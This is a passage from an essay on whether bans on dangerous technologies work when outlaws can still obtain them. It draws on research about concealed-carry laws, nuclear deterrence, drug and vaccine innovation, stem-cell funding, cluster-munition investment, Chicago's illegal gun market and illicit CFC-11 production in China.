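The ban on the weapon did harm only because *d* was large. Researchers have studied this sort of protection most closely for guns carried in public. In 1980 most American states either gave no permits to carry a concealed handgun or let officials refuse them, but many have since adopted "shall-issue" or right-to-carry laws, which guarantee a permit to anyone who meets set requirements such as a background check (VerBruggen 2022, *More Guns, Same Amount of Crime?*). These laws are roughly a ban in reverse. They add lawful gun carriers to streets that already have armed criminals, so crime should fall if *d* is large.

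John Lott and David Mustard argued in 1997 that laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns reduced violent crime. They compared how violent crime changed from 1977 to 1992 in places with and without these laws, and suggested that some criminals had moved to property crime to avoid armed victims. In 2005 a panel of the US National Research Council reviewed the research. Fifteen of its sixteen members found that the results changed too much with the choice of control variables to support any conclusion. The other member, James Q. Wilson, thought there was evidence that the laws had reduced murders.

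Donohue, Aneja and Weber (2017), in *Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime*, extended the data to 2014 and controlled for the numbers of police and prisoners, which Lott and Mustard had left out. In their preferred model, violent crime was about 9 per cent higher after a state adopted a right-to-carry law. But they found no significant effect when they tested for a change in the trend of crime rather than its level.

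They also used a method called synthetic control. For each of 33 states that adopted a law between 1981 and 2007, they combined other states into a weighted average whose earlier crime rates closely matched that state's, and used it to estimate what would have happened without the law. After ten years, violent crime in the states with the laws was 13 to 15 per cent higher than these estimates. Neither method found a statistically significant effect on murder.

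Other researchers dispute these results. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a review, cites a commentary that repeated the analysis and found that violent crime fell more often than it rose. It also cites a separate study in which homicide rose in only one of eight states, New Mexico.

RAND's reviewers have become more confident that shall-issue laws increase violent crime. In *Effects of Concealed-Carry Laws on Violent Crime* (2020), they rated the evidence for this as only "limited", and the evidence on homicide as inconclusive. RAND (2026) announced the last planned edition of its review, which covers 207 studies and 18 types of gun policy. According to Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, that edition gives the top rating, "supportive", to the evidence that these laws increase violent crime and homicide.

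More than half the states now require no permit at all. In *Guns in Public*, Susan Parker describes her July 2026 study of eleven states that dropped the requirement between 2015 and 2019. She compared monthly figures from police agencies in those states with figures from agencies in states that had not. Violent crime rose by about 7 per cent in the following year and assaults with firearms by about 12 per cent, while assaults with other weapons did not change significantly. This suggests that the increase was due to guns, since a general rise in violence would probably have affected both kinds of assault. But the study follows each state for only a year, and most of these states are less urban and less violent than average.

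These figures measure the net result of the crimes that armed citizens prevent and the crimes that more guns cause, so they don't isolate *d*. A rise of 13 per cent could occur because carrying guns prevents nothing and adds 13 per cent, or because it prevents 10 per cent and adds 23. Napoletano reports that RAND found major gaps in the research on defensive gun use. A decision about a law depends on the net result, and on balance the recent evidence suggests that it is harmful. But these laws concern carrying guns in public, so the figures provide little evidence about a ban on keeping one at home.

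### Deterrence and stolen guns

Victims rarely defend themselves with a gun. Donohue and colleagues cite a five-year American study in which victims of violent crime used or threatened to use one in 0.8 per cent of cases. An FBI study of 160 shooting attacks between 2000 and 2013 found that unarmed citizens ended 21 of them by restraining the attacker. A serving Marine was the only armed private citizen, apart from security guards, to end an attack.

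But guns can be a strong deterrent even if they are rarely used. The economist David Friedman imagines that one little old lady in ten carries a gun, and that one in ten of those would kill a mugger who attacked her. One mugging in a hundred would then end with the mugger's death, and most muggers would give up mugging rather than take that risk for the contents of a handbag.

This assumes that muggers either carry on as before or give up. Donohue and colleagues reply that muggers can also hit the old lady first or bring a gun of their own. In one survey of people in prison for gun offences, two-thirds said the chance of meeting an armed victim was very or somewhat important in their decision to use a gun. After states adopted right-to-carry laws, the share of robberies committed with a firearm rose by 18 per cent, with no sign that total robberies fell.

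Car thefts fell in different parts of the United States when Lojack, a concealed tracking device for cars, came on the market there. Donohue, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Why Does Right-to-Carry Cause Violent Crime to Increase?*, mention this as evidence that protection criminals can't see may help even people who don't have it. But the chance of a tracker gives a car thief no reason to be more violent, whereas a robber who expects his victim to have a gun may well shoot first.

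Their paper is mainly about how lawful guns help outlaws. They estimate that right-to-carry laws in 65 cities with more than 250,000 people increased violent crime by 20 per cent and gun thefts by about 50 per cent, partly because people leave guns in cars. The share of violent crimes that the police solved fell by about 9 per cent. The rise in thefts and the fall in solved crimes may together explain at least 30 per cent of the increase in violent crime. If this is right, lawful carrying increases *k*, and the assumption that *k′* equals *k* is too favourable to opponents of a ban.

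Lott disagrees here too. In a paper reported by the NRA (2024), he and Carl Moody used the number of permit holders instead of the date of the law and found no evidence that concealed carrying significantly increased gun thefts or made the police less effective.

### Nuclear deterrence

The case for a large *d* is stronger for nuclear weapons. Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that their gradual spread to more countries might be better than no spread. He reasoned that governments start conventional wars partly because they expect to win with bearable losses. To deter an attack, a nuclear state only needs to be able to destroy a few of the attacker's cities in return, and even a modest chance of that makes leaders very cautious. On this view, a small arsenal that can survive a first strike is enough, and each new holder becomes less likely to be attacked.

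Scott Sagan replied that this describes what a rational government would do, but that military organisations are the ones handling the weapons. Officers may favour attacking a rival before it has finished its own bomb. They may leave missiles vulnerable to a surprise attack because that suits the organisation's routines. Complicated systems also have accidents that nobody planned for. Waltz thinks *d* is large, while Sagan thinks it is smaller and that *a* and *c* are too large to ignore.

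India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought each other in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999. The war doesn't settle much between Waltz and Sagan, because Waltz could point out that it stayed small, while Sagan could point out that the bomb had not prevented it and may have made Pakistan feel safer in sending troops.

Protection and danger are also hard to separate here. A force that can retaliate within minutes is harder to destroy in a surprise attack, so it deters better, but its operators have less time to recognise a false alarm. The round-the-clock bomber flights of the Cold War raised both *d* and *a*. Deterrence also depends on threatening something the attacker values, such as a government's cities, so it may fail against a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which has no cities to lose and may welcome its own destruction.

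### When defenders gain and when attackers do

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that in some fields, when attackers and defenders both invest more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later. In software, for example, an attacker needs a flaw that the defender has missed, and with enough effort on both sides the defender misses very few.

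Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find any given flaw with probability *q*. On average, the attacker has 100 × *q*(1 − *q*) flaws that the defender hasn't fixed. That number is 9 when *q* is 0.1, rises to 25 when *q* is 0.5, then falls to 9 at 0.9 and about 1 at 0.99.

If a new tool has raised *q* to 0.9 for everyone and a ban takes it away from only the defender, the defender goes back to finding a tenth of the flaws, and the attacker has 81 usable ones instead of 9. Lawful possession was therefore preventing nearly nine-tenths of the harm. This is close to the strongest argument against a ban on possession, but it depends on the defender fixing each flaw soon after finding it. If half the users never install the fix, much of the advantage disappears.

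### Things that spread by themselves

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, released a dozen or two European rabbits, believing that a few could do little harm. Bostrom and colleagues recount that the rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other Australians could have imported rabbits, but owning some would not have protected them from Austin's.

Possession normally protects people by letting them stop an attacker during the attack or threaten to punish him afterwards. Neither works well against something that reproduces. Once it is loose, it spreads without help, so shooting or arresting the person who released it doesn't stop it. A second stock of the same organism can't cancel out the first and may escape as well. Threatening to release it in return would deter only an attacker who didn't expect to suffer from his own release. Threats also don't prevent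 accidents, since no one decides to cause them.

A laboratory that keeps a dangerous virus is a partial exception if it uses the virus to develop a vaccine. In that case *d* is above zero, but the protection comes from the vaccine rather than from keeping the virus, and one or two laboratories may be enough to produce it. Even this exception seems weak for mirror bacteria, because countermeasures would protect only a fraction of the plants and animals at risk.

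When *d* is close to zero, each additional lawful laboratory adds only its own *a*, so twenty careful laboratories are roughly twenty times as dangerous as one. In the organism case, the ban lengthens the average wait for a catastrophe from about 5 years to about 45. But an irreversible escape has to happen only once, and the risk from the two remaining outlaws builds up every year. The chance of a catastrophe within fifty years would still be 67 per cent.

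## How a ban lowers the reward for building

A ban can stop a builder even if the police never find him, because the project may no longer be worth paying for. A company that is thinking of developing a product can estimate its value roughly like this:

value = (chance of success × sales) − cost of money, inputs and staff − expected penalties

"Sales" here means what a successful product would earn after manufacturing costs, in today's money. Expected penalties are the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. If the value is negative, a company that only wants profit won't start.

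### Which terms a ban changes

A ban on use mainly reduces sales, because lawful customers stop buying. The builder can still legally develop the product and may sell it abroad, or to the state if the state is exempt. A ban on possession reduces sales further, because lawful customers can't own the product even if they never use it.

A ban on production exposes the builder to penalties and raises costs, because ordinary suppliers will not knowingly deal with an illegal factory. A ban on research lowers the chance of success, since the builder can't test openly or ask outside experts for help. Staff may also want extra pay for the risk of prison. A ban on investment makes it more expensive to raise money but doesn't affect sales, so a company with enough cash of its own can ignore it.

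Take an invented company that is considering a new sedative. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| | Legal | Under a ban on production and sale |
|---|---|---|
| Sales if the drug succeeds | 1,000 | 300 |
| Chance of success | 20% | 10% |
| **Expected sales** | 200 | 30 |
| Inputs and staff | 100 | 130 |
| Cost of money | 20 | 50 |
| Expected penalties | 0 | 40 |
| **Value of the project** | +80 | −190 |

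The project is well worth funding if it is legal, but it has no realistic prospect of breaking even under the ban. The 300 already includes the higher prices that illegal markets often charge. To break even, the company would need sales of 2,200, more than twice what the whole legal market would have paid.

Losing the lawful customers would by itself make the project unprofitable, because expected sales would fall to 60 and the project costs 120 even when it is legal. The other effects of the ban are smaller. The penalties alone would leave the project worth 40, and the higher costs alone would leave it worth 20. Even weak enforcement against builders can therefore end a commercial project, provided that most customers obey the law.

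The prospect of a ban can also stop a project. The company needs sales of at least 600 to break even. If it thinks there is an even chance that a ban will wipe out the market before the drug is ready, its expected sales are only 500, and it drops the project.

A ban is less likely to stop development if it comes late. Suppose the company has already spent 90 of the 120 when a ban on use cuts sales to 300. Finishing the drug costs another 30 and brings in an expected 60, so the company finishes it, although it would never have started if the ban had already been in place.

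Real companies also choose how much to spend. *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues, 2025) adapts a simple model of this choice from the economist William Nordhaus. Each extra dollar of research raises the chance of success by a little less than the one before, so the company stops when another dollar would add no more than a dollar of expected profit. The company stops sooner if the market shrinks, so a moderate loss of sales makes some projects smaller without ending them. Current profits matter too, because outside money usually costs a company more than its own. Closing a legal business therefore takes away the company's cheapest source of funds for its next project.

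### Builders who want something other than money

The calculation applies to a builder who wants profit, the motive a ban weakens most. A government that wants a weapon pays for it with taxes and uses it itself, so lost sales hardly matter. A ban affects a military programme mainly if the government decides to obey it, or if the programme's civilian suppliers shrink.

The prospect of lost sales also does little to deter ideologues. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, did not plan to sell the nuclear weapons it wanted. A ban can still make such a project more expensive and less likely to succeed, and ideologues usually depend on people with more ordinary motives. A founder who would work for nothing still has to pay engineers and may need investors who expect a return.

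The effect of a ban on researchers motivated mainly by curiosity is harder to judge. They don't need customers, but they do need a salary and a laboratory, which a research ban puts at risk. Unlike soldiers or believers, they may lose little by switching to another problem, because there are plenty of other interesting ones, most of them legal.

People who favour research bans often argue that scientists want to publish their work and be respected for it. If so, even a ban that is easy to evade would discourage them, because secret work earns no credit. This seems right as far as publication goes, because a scientist who can't tell anyone about a discovery gets no prize and will find it hard to get the next job.

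But respect comes largely from other scientists, who may not share the government's view. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) describes how the chemical company DuPont enforced strong patent rights over mice bred to develop cancer. Researchers who used the mice saw this as an attack on their freedom. They tried to get round the patents or ignored them, and those with the most resources did so the most. Their colleagues were unlikely to shun them for it. The wish for credit therefore helps a ban when scientists in the field think the work is wrong, as many biologists now do with mirror bacteria, but it may encourage evasion when they think the ban is wrong.

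A ban therefore removes many of the people who were building for money or a career. There may be far fewer builders left, but those who remain are more likely to be governments or people motivated by belief.

### How closely research follows the market

The argument so far assumes that builders respond to expected sales, and the best evidence for this comes from medicine. A good drug creates its own market, so comparing drugs with large and small markets is weak evidence. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Linn avoided this problem by using the ageing of the American baby-boom generation. As that generation moved into middle age, the market for drugs used by the young shrank and the market for drugs used by the middle-aged grew, regardless of how good the drugs were.

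Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn sorted US drug approvals from 1970 to 2000 into 33 categories and used the population's age and income to estimate each category's potential market. When this potential market was 1 per cent larger, companies brought about 4 per cent more new non-generic drugs to market. This large response is more plausible because actual use of the drugs also seems to have grown by about 4 per cent for each 1 per cent of potential growth, so the number of new drugs rose roughly in proportion to the actual market. The number of drugs with entirely new active ingredients seemed to depend on the market expected five years later, which suggests that companies plan ahead.

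The result for non-generic drugs falls by about half and loses statistical significance if small categories count as much as large ones. Acemoglu and Linn point out that they measured how companies divide research between types of drug, and that total research may respond quite differently. When they removed the controls for changes over time that affect all drugs, the 4 per cent figure fell to about 0.2 per cent. They think other changes during those decades explain at least part of the difference.

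For most bans, how research is divided among products is arguably a more relevant measure than the total amount. A company that can no longer sell sedatives can develop painkillers instead, so a ban on one product may end nearly all research on it while total research hardly falls. If a ban covers a whole field, developers in that field have fewer alternatives to work on.

Finkelstein, in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), studied vaccines. She used three American policies that made vaccines against six diseases, or groups of diseases, more profitable:

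- In 1986 Congress set up a compensation fund that protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits.
- In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants.
- In 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to cover flu vaccination in full.

None of these policies was meant to encourage research, and she found no sign that companies had increased their work on these vaccines beforehand. She compared new clinical trials for the affected diseases with those for 26 diseases that the policies did not affect. Before the policies, each affected disease had about 0.5 new trials a year. Afterwards it had 1.2 to 1.3 more a year than the comparison predicted, an increase of about two and a half times the original number. After seven years, approvals of new vaccines rose as well.

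The compensation fund reduced what companies expected to lose in court without changing the number of customers. Trials of vaccines against whooping cough and against diphtheria and tetanus increased substantially after it, but trials for polio and for measles, mumps and rubella hardly changed. If removing an expected legal cost encourages builders, adding one should discourage them.

For hepatitis B and flu vaccines, each extra dollar of expected yearly sales led to about 6 cents a year of extra spending on development. Finkelstein found no clear effect on animal testing or patents, though her data on those were poorer and she may have missed one. But the lack of an effect would make sense if profit mostly drives the expensive last stage, while universities and public funders pay for much of the early science. A ban that only destroys the market might then stop finished products while most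 of the underlying knowledge keeps growing.

Later estimates are generally lower than Acemoglu and Linn's. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, used sales from fourteen countries and predicted market size from deaths and national income. They found that a 10 per cent larger market attracts only about 2.3 per cent more new drugs, or one for every $2.5 billion of additional revenue. They suggest that larger markets attract more competitors, which reduces profit margins, or that companies have already used the easiest ideas. Filson and colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that a 10 per cent fall in expected US revenue probably reduces drug innovation by 2.5 to 15 per cent in the long run. The effect has the same direction in every study they reviewed, but they say a reasonable sceptic could question each estimate.

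A ban is a much bigger change than any of these. If a ban removed 90 per cent of sales and the same relationship held throughout, research would fall by 44 per cent at the low end of Filson's range and by 97 per cent at the high end. Nobody has tested the relationship over so large a drop in sales, and it probably doesn't stay constant. Fixed costs suggest a steeper fall, because a company must pay them in full to develop a drug, even if it expects only a tenth of the sales.

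Research spending can also rise after a policy that should reduce it. In 2022 the Inflation Reduction Act allowed Medicare to negotiate lower prices for some drugs. *Sustaining pharmaceutical innovation after the Inflation Reduction Act* (2025) reports that research spending by drug companies and investment in biotechnology were higher in the six quarters after the law passed than in the six before. Spending might have risen even more without the law, and the first negotiated prices took effect only in 2026, so this doesn't refute the other studies. But it suggests that research spending won't always fall quickly or visibly when a government reduces a future market.

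### Stem cells: when one funder withdraws

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. In 1998 the biologist James Thomson and his colleagues isolated human ones, which at the time required destroying an embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal money for research on existing cell lines but refused it for creating or studying new ones. States, companies and charities could still fund that work, so the policy mainly made money harder to get and was much weaker than a ban on research or investment.

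It also required scientists with federal grants to keep any work on new cell lines in a physically separate laboratory. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* quotes Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, who said he was "limiting my effort in this field" because it took time and resources from other work. The approved lines were a poor substitute, since mouse cells had contaminated most of them.

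Furman and colleagues counted later papers that cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells, and compared the counts for American scientists and scientists elsewhere before and after 2001. They made the same comparison for RNA interference, a method of switching genes off. Research on it also began growing quickly in 1998, but the policy did not cover it. By this measure, American stem-cell research was 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level.

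Most of the shortfall came in 2001 to 2003, and American research recovered between 2004 and 2007. Scientists at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely. Scientists who worked with foreign colleagues lost less than those who did not. Harvard and other universities raised private money, and private funding seems to have roughly matched public funding in the years after the decision. State money came too late to start the recovery, because the first state to pay out research grants, New Jersey, did so only in December 2005.

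Some of the early fall may have had other causes. The Bush administration froze applications for federal grants before it announced the policy, so scientists faced months of uncertainty. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries were increasing their commitment to the field, which would make American research look weaker by comparison even if it had not shrunk. If American work on RNA interference did unusually well, it was too high a standard to measure against. The 35 to 40 per cent is also a shortfall against expectations. The Clinton administration had invited grant applications but never awarded any grants, so Bush's policy provided the first federal money for this research.

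*Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, goes further and argues that the policy increased funding worldwide by provoking states, companies and philanthropists to step in. It may have, but some of that money would probably have come anyway because the field was so promising. The citation study can't settle the question because it measured America's position relative to other countries, not the total amount of research worldwide.

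The recovery depended on other funders being free to pay, and an investment ban would have applied to Harvard's donors too. The actual restriction left every other source of money open, yet it still seems to have held American research back for two or three years.

### Supersonic flight: a ban that removes part of the market

Since April 1973, US regulations have forbidden civil aircraft to fly faster than sound over land because of the noise of the sonic boom. Anyone may still build a supersonic airliner, but it can't fly faster than sound between New York and Los Angeles. The ban applies only to use in one territory, so it affects builders almost entirely by reducing sales.

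British Airways and Air France flew 14 Concordes between 1976 and 2003, mostly across the Atlantic, and no supersonic airliner has replaced them. The ban could help explain this, but supersonic airliners had lost much of their support before it took effect. Congress stopped funding Boeing's in 1971, and Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concordes in January 1973. Regulators had proposed the ban in 1970, so the companies may have expected it. Concorde also used far more fuel per passenger than a jumbo jet, and the price of oil rose steeply at the end of 1973.

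The Soviet Union's Tupolev Tu-144 flew over Soviet land, where the American rule did not apply, but it carried passengers for only about seven months. Two of the aircraft crashed, and it was expensive to run. A supersonic airliner was evidently a poor business in the 1970s even without the ban.

The ban on supersonic flight over land probably did more to discourage later attempts to build supersonic passenger aircraft, when the technology had improved but the loss of overland routes still made the market smaller. It did not stop the American company Boom, founded in 2014, from raising money for an airliner that would fly at supersonic speed over the oceans. Another American company, Aerion, planned a supersonic business jet but closed in 2021 because it could not raise enough money.

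In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the ban on civilian supersonic flight over land within 180 days and replace it with noise limits. The order did not itself lift the ban, because the agency has to change its own regulations. Even a large rise in investment after a repeal would not prove that the ban had been holding builders back, because the aircraft are changing too. In January 2025 Boom's test aircraft broke the sound barrier without an audible boom on the ground.

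### Cluster munitions: banning the investment

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters many smaller explosives. Some fail to go off and can kill civilians years later. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which took effect in 2010, bans their use, production, stockpiling and transfer. More than a hundred states have joined, but the United States, Russia, China, Israel, South Korea and Singapore have not.

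The treaty also forbids members to assist anyone in making the weapons. Members disagree about whether that includes investing in a manufacturer. Belgium banned such investment in 2007, before the treaty existed, and Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand and several other countries later restricted it. These laws can affect a company even in a country that has rejected the treaty, if the company wants money from investors the laws cover.

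Several such companies stopped making cluster munitions or said they would. Singapore Technologies Engineering said in 2015 that it no longer made them. The American company Textron announced in 2016 that it would end production. The Israeli company Elbit bought a manufacturer, IMI Systems, in 2018 and said it would discontinue IMI's cluster munitions.

Investors can have this much influence because the weapon is a small sideline for these large companies. Suppose a company has raised $10 billion from investors and earns $10 million a year from cluster munitions. If so many funds refuse to hold its shares or bonds that its cost of capital rises by 0.1 percentage points, the company pays an extra $10 million a year on the full $10 billion, which cancels its profit from the weapon. A company that makes only the weapon has no other business to protect, and a state factory may not need private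 investors.

Textron may have ended production for other reasons. It blamed weak orders and the difficulty of getting American approval for foreign sales. Earlier in 2016, the US government had held up deliveries to Saudi Arabia, which had used the weapons in Yemen. Losing customers might have ended production even if every European fund had been willing to invest. The treaty may have contributed by making the weapons embarrassing to buy, but it is hard to separate this effect from that of the investment laws. A company can also sell or spin off the business instead of stopping production. In South Korea, Hanwha moved its cluster-munitions work into a separate company in 2020, which may have satisfied its investors while production continued.

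Since 2025 some governments have moved back towards cluster munitions. Lithuania left the convention in March 2025, the first country to do so, because it wanted the weapons available for defence against Russia. In September 2025 the US Army reportedly agreed to buy new cluster shells from Tomer, a company owned by the Israeli state. Russia's war in Ukraine, where both sides have used cluster munitions, is a more likely cause of these decisions than any change in the investment laws. Private investors could do little to prevent the American purchase, since one government was paying and another owned the factory.

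## Whether illegal builders can manage without a legal industry

Some builders can do without lawful customers and investors, but they still need parts, machines and people. The second premise of the outlaw argument is that a ban does not reduce this supply. That could be true if outlaws never depended on the legal industry, or if they can keep building for a long time with what it leaves behind.

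### What outlaws take from legal builders

Illegal builders can take four things from a legal industry: finished goods, inputs and machines, trained people, and published knowledge. They rarely pay the full cost of any of them. A thief pays nothing for a stolen pistol, and a secret laboratory that recruits a chemist doesn't pay for the chemist's university education. Such benefits are called spillover.

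After a ban on production, the resources that illegal builders get from a legal industry run out at different speeds. Finished goods last until people use them up or wear them out, which may take months for a medicine and a century for a well-kept rifle. Inputs and machines soon become scarce if only the banned industry bought them, but they stay on sale if other industries need them too. Trained people retire over thirty or forty years, and nobody replaces them if it is illegal to teach or practise the skill. Published knowledge doesn't run out, but it is often less useful than it looks, because people learn many laboratory skills by working next to someone who has them. A production ban may therefore achieve little in its first years and much more later.

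### How long a small group has to wait

Most small groups can't afford a new technology when it first appears. They have to wait for the price to fall, and the legal industry usually causes most of that fall.

Let *C* be today's cost, *B* the group's budget and *g* the factor by which the cost falls each year. After *t* years the cost is *C*/*g*<sup>*t*</sup>. The group can afford the technology once this has fallen to *B*, which happens after

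*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*g*)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the technology costs 100 times the group's budget and the cost falls to a third every year, the wait is about 4.2 years. If the cost falls by a factor of only 1.3 a year, the wait is 17.6 years.

| Cost today, as a multiple of the budget | Wait if *g* = 3 | Wait if *g* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 8.8 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 17.6 years |
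| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 26.3 years |

A ban on research can therefore delay illegal builders the police don't know about, because it may lower *g*. The earlier the ban, the longer the delay. If *g* stays at 3 for two more years before a ban lowers it to 1.3, the cost will already have fallen ninefold, and the total wait will be about 11 years instead of the 17.6 years under an immediate ban.

The ban achieves much less if the cost is falling for other reasons. Suppose that research in the banned field cuts the cost by a factor of 1.3 a year and progress in other industries cuts it by a further factor of 2.3, which together make a *g* of about 3. Ending the banned research lengthens the wait only from 4.2 years to 5.5. Something like this is true of biology. By US government figures, reading a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, so *g* averaged about 1.8 for two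 decades. Medical research drove most of that fall, and a ban on making one dangerous organism would hardly have slowed it. (How much of *g* a ban could remove is also a central question for advanced AI, where training costs have been falling quickly.)

The formula assumes a constant budget. If a group with a hundredth of the money it needs raises its budget by 20 per cent a year, its wait at a *g* of 1.3 drops from 17.6 years to 10.4. A state that can already pay does not have to wait. But a ban on production can raise the cost, *C*. A tenfold rise adds 8.8 years to the wait at a *g* of 1.3, but only 2.1 years at a *g* of 3.

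None of this helps if the knowledge is already public and the materials are cheap. *C* is then below *B* from the start, so there is no wait for a research ban to lengthen.

### The illegal gun market in Chicago

Armed criminals in the United States mostly use ready-made guns that other people first bought legally. *Underground Gun Markets* (Cook, Ludwig and colleagues, 2007) puts the number of guns in private hands at 200 to 250 million. Every year, thieves take half a million or more, and private owners sell another 2 to 3 million without any regulation.

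A ban on production alone would take a very long time to disarm criminals. At half a million thefts a year, thieves would need four centuries to steal 200 million guns. To work sooner, a ban has to reduce the number of guns in people's homes or make it harder for criminals to get guns from their owners.

Chicago had tried to do both. From 1982 the city banned handguns except those that owners had already registered, and it had almost no gun shops. One gang member said in 1992 that buying a gun was like going through a drive-through window. The sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh, who worked with Cook and Ludwig, interviewed young people, gang leaders, thieves and gun brokers in a poor part of the South Side with about 48,000 residents. Most of them had far more trouble than that:

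- Brokers sold guns for $150 to $350 that cost $50 to $100 on the legal market.
- Between 30 and 40 per cent of the brokers' attempted deals fell through.
- Of 17 people who stole regularly, only one said he could find a gun in less than a week.
- One young man paid $50 for ten bullets, when the same money would have bought 500 legally.

By Venkatesh's estimate, people in the area bought no more than 1,400 guns a year. They made at least 200,000 purchases of cocaine.

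Cook and colleagues think guns were hard to buy because the market was illegal and had few buyers and sellers. Gun sellers could not advertise on eBay, as sellers of a legal product with few buyers can. They also had too few customers to build up a reputation or make a street corner known for guns, as cocaine sellers do for cocaine. Gangs were well placed to enter the trade but mostly stayed out, because guns attracted police attention that threatened their much larger profits from drugs.

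The handgun ban itself may have contributed little to this. Nobody counts the guns in each county, so researchers estimate ownership from the share of suicides that involve a gun. After the ban, that share fell by 4.3 percentage points in Cook County, which includes Chicago. It fell more where the ban did not apply, by 8.8 points in the neighbouring counties and 6.0 in the rest of Illinois. Cook and colleagues give more weight to the scarcity of guns in Chicago before 1982 and to the police's long-standing practice of searching for them. They say the ban may have helped in ways they couldn't measure, for instance by keeping gun shops out of high-crime areas.

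When fewer people own guns lawfully, criminals seem to have fewer guns too. In the 200 most populous American counties, each extra percentage point in the share of suicides committed with a gun, a proxy for gun ownership, went with a rise of about a third of a point in the share of homicides and robberies committed with one. The result hardly changed when the researchers allowed for differences in population, race, urbanisation and burglary rates. Interviews also show some of the ways people get guns they are not legally allowed to have. Among 116 young gun owners who were not in gangs, 40 per cent had got their gun from a relative and 17 per cent from a licensed security guard.

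Criminals vary widely around these averages. Cook and Ludwig, in *Transactions Costs in the Underground Gun Market*, point out that some well-connected criminals get guns easily while others find it difficult and expensive. A law that makes guns hard to get for most criminals can still prevent many shootings. A similar law would be less reassuring for a technology that a single outlaw could use to cause a catastrophe, because the outlaw who wants it most may also be the best connected.

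### Homemade guns

Premise two is more convincing for homemade guns. In July 2022 a man used one to kill Shinzo Abe, the former Japanese prime minister. Japan has some of the strictest gun laws in the world, but the killer didn't need a dealer or previous owner to supply the weapon. The murder showed that a determined person can build a gun, but very few Japanese criminals seem to do it, and Japan has only a handful of gun deaths in a typical year.

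Homemade guns are much more common in the United States. Police asked the federal firearms agency to trace about 1,600 of them in 2017 and about 19,000 in 2021, though some of this increase may come from better reporting. Many began as kits that lawful companies sold without a background check, so their makers depended on a legal industry too. In 2022 the agency started treating some kits as firearms, and the Supreme Court upheld its rule in March 2025. The rule doesn't stop people from making all the parts themselves, which 3D printers have made easier. If more people do this, getting ammunition may become the main obstacle, as it already was for many people in Chicago.

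### CFC-11: an illegal industry inside a legal one

Manufacturers used to make insulating foam with CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. Countries agreed under a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, to stop producing it by 2010. Old foam still leaks the gas slowly, but emissions should have kept falling. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) estimated that annual emissions instead rose by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, after 2012. Countries were reporting almost no production at the time.

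Air samples showed that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was still falling, but only about half as fast as before. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which suggested a new source in the north. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, high readings of CFC-11 began to coincide with high readings of other industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues estimated that changes in air circulation could account for at most half of the apparent rise in emissions.

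Other scientists then used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which are much closer to the source. Their Dialogue Earth article, *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, describes how they used weather data to simulate how pollution travelled to the two stations. They found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to Nature Asia. This explained roughly half of the global increase. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

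The illegal producers had lawful companies as customers. Dialogue Earth's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty* cites some manufacturers who told the *New York Times* that the legal substitute had become scarce and expensive. Undercover investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, found 18 companies in ten provinces using CFC-11. EIA's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone killer gases* puts illegal production at roughly 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. That is several times the extra emissions, which is possible because most of the gas can stay inside the foam for years.

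The producers also depended on lawful companies for their main raw material, carbon tetrachloride, a by-product of legal chemical plants. According to a Chinese government report published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP, 2019), China ordered these plants to install online monitoring in 2019. Seven had done so by the end of September, and the others were due to finish by the end of the year. A small number of large plants is easier to monitor than every workshop that makes foam.

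Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level in 2008–2012. Emissions from eastern China also returned to their earlier level. Carbon tetrachloride emissions there had dropped a year or two before, as expected if factories had stopped making CFC-11. The online monitoring came too late to explain most of the decline. Inspections in 2018 and 2019 are a more likely cause, though production may have started falling before they began.

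Liu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise and sets back progress*, think other researchers have overestimated illegal production of CFC-11. They calculated how much CFC-11 old products would have released in 2014–2018 if nobody had made any more, allowing for wide differences in how long buildings last and what happens to the foam afterwards. They estimate 43,000 tonnes a year, with a range of 26,000 to 56,000, while atmospheric measurements suggest total emissions of about 69,000. They also note that Chinese inspectors visited 1,172 companies in the foam supply chain, found ten small ones that had used CFC-11, and seized only about 30 tonnes of it.

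That seizure is tiny next to EIA's estimate, so either the inspectors missed most of the illegal gas or there was much less of it than EIA believes. But old foam doesn't easily explain why emissions dropped so sharply in 2019. Some illegal production seems very likely, though the amount is uncertain.

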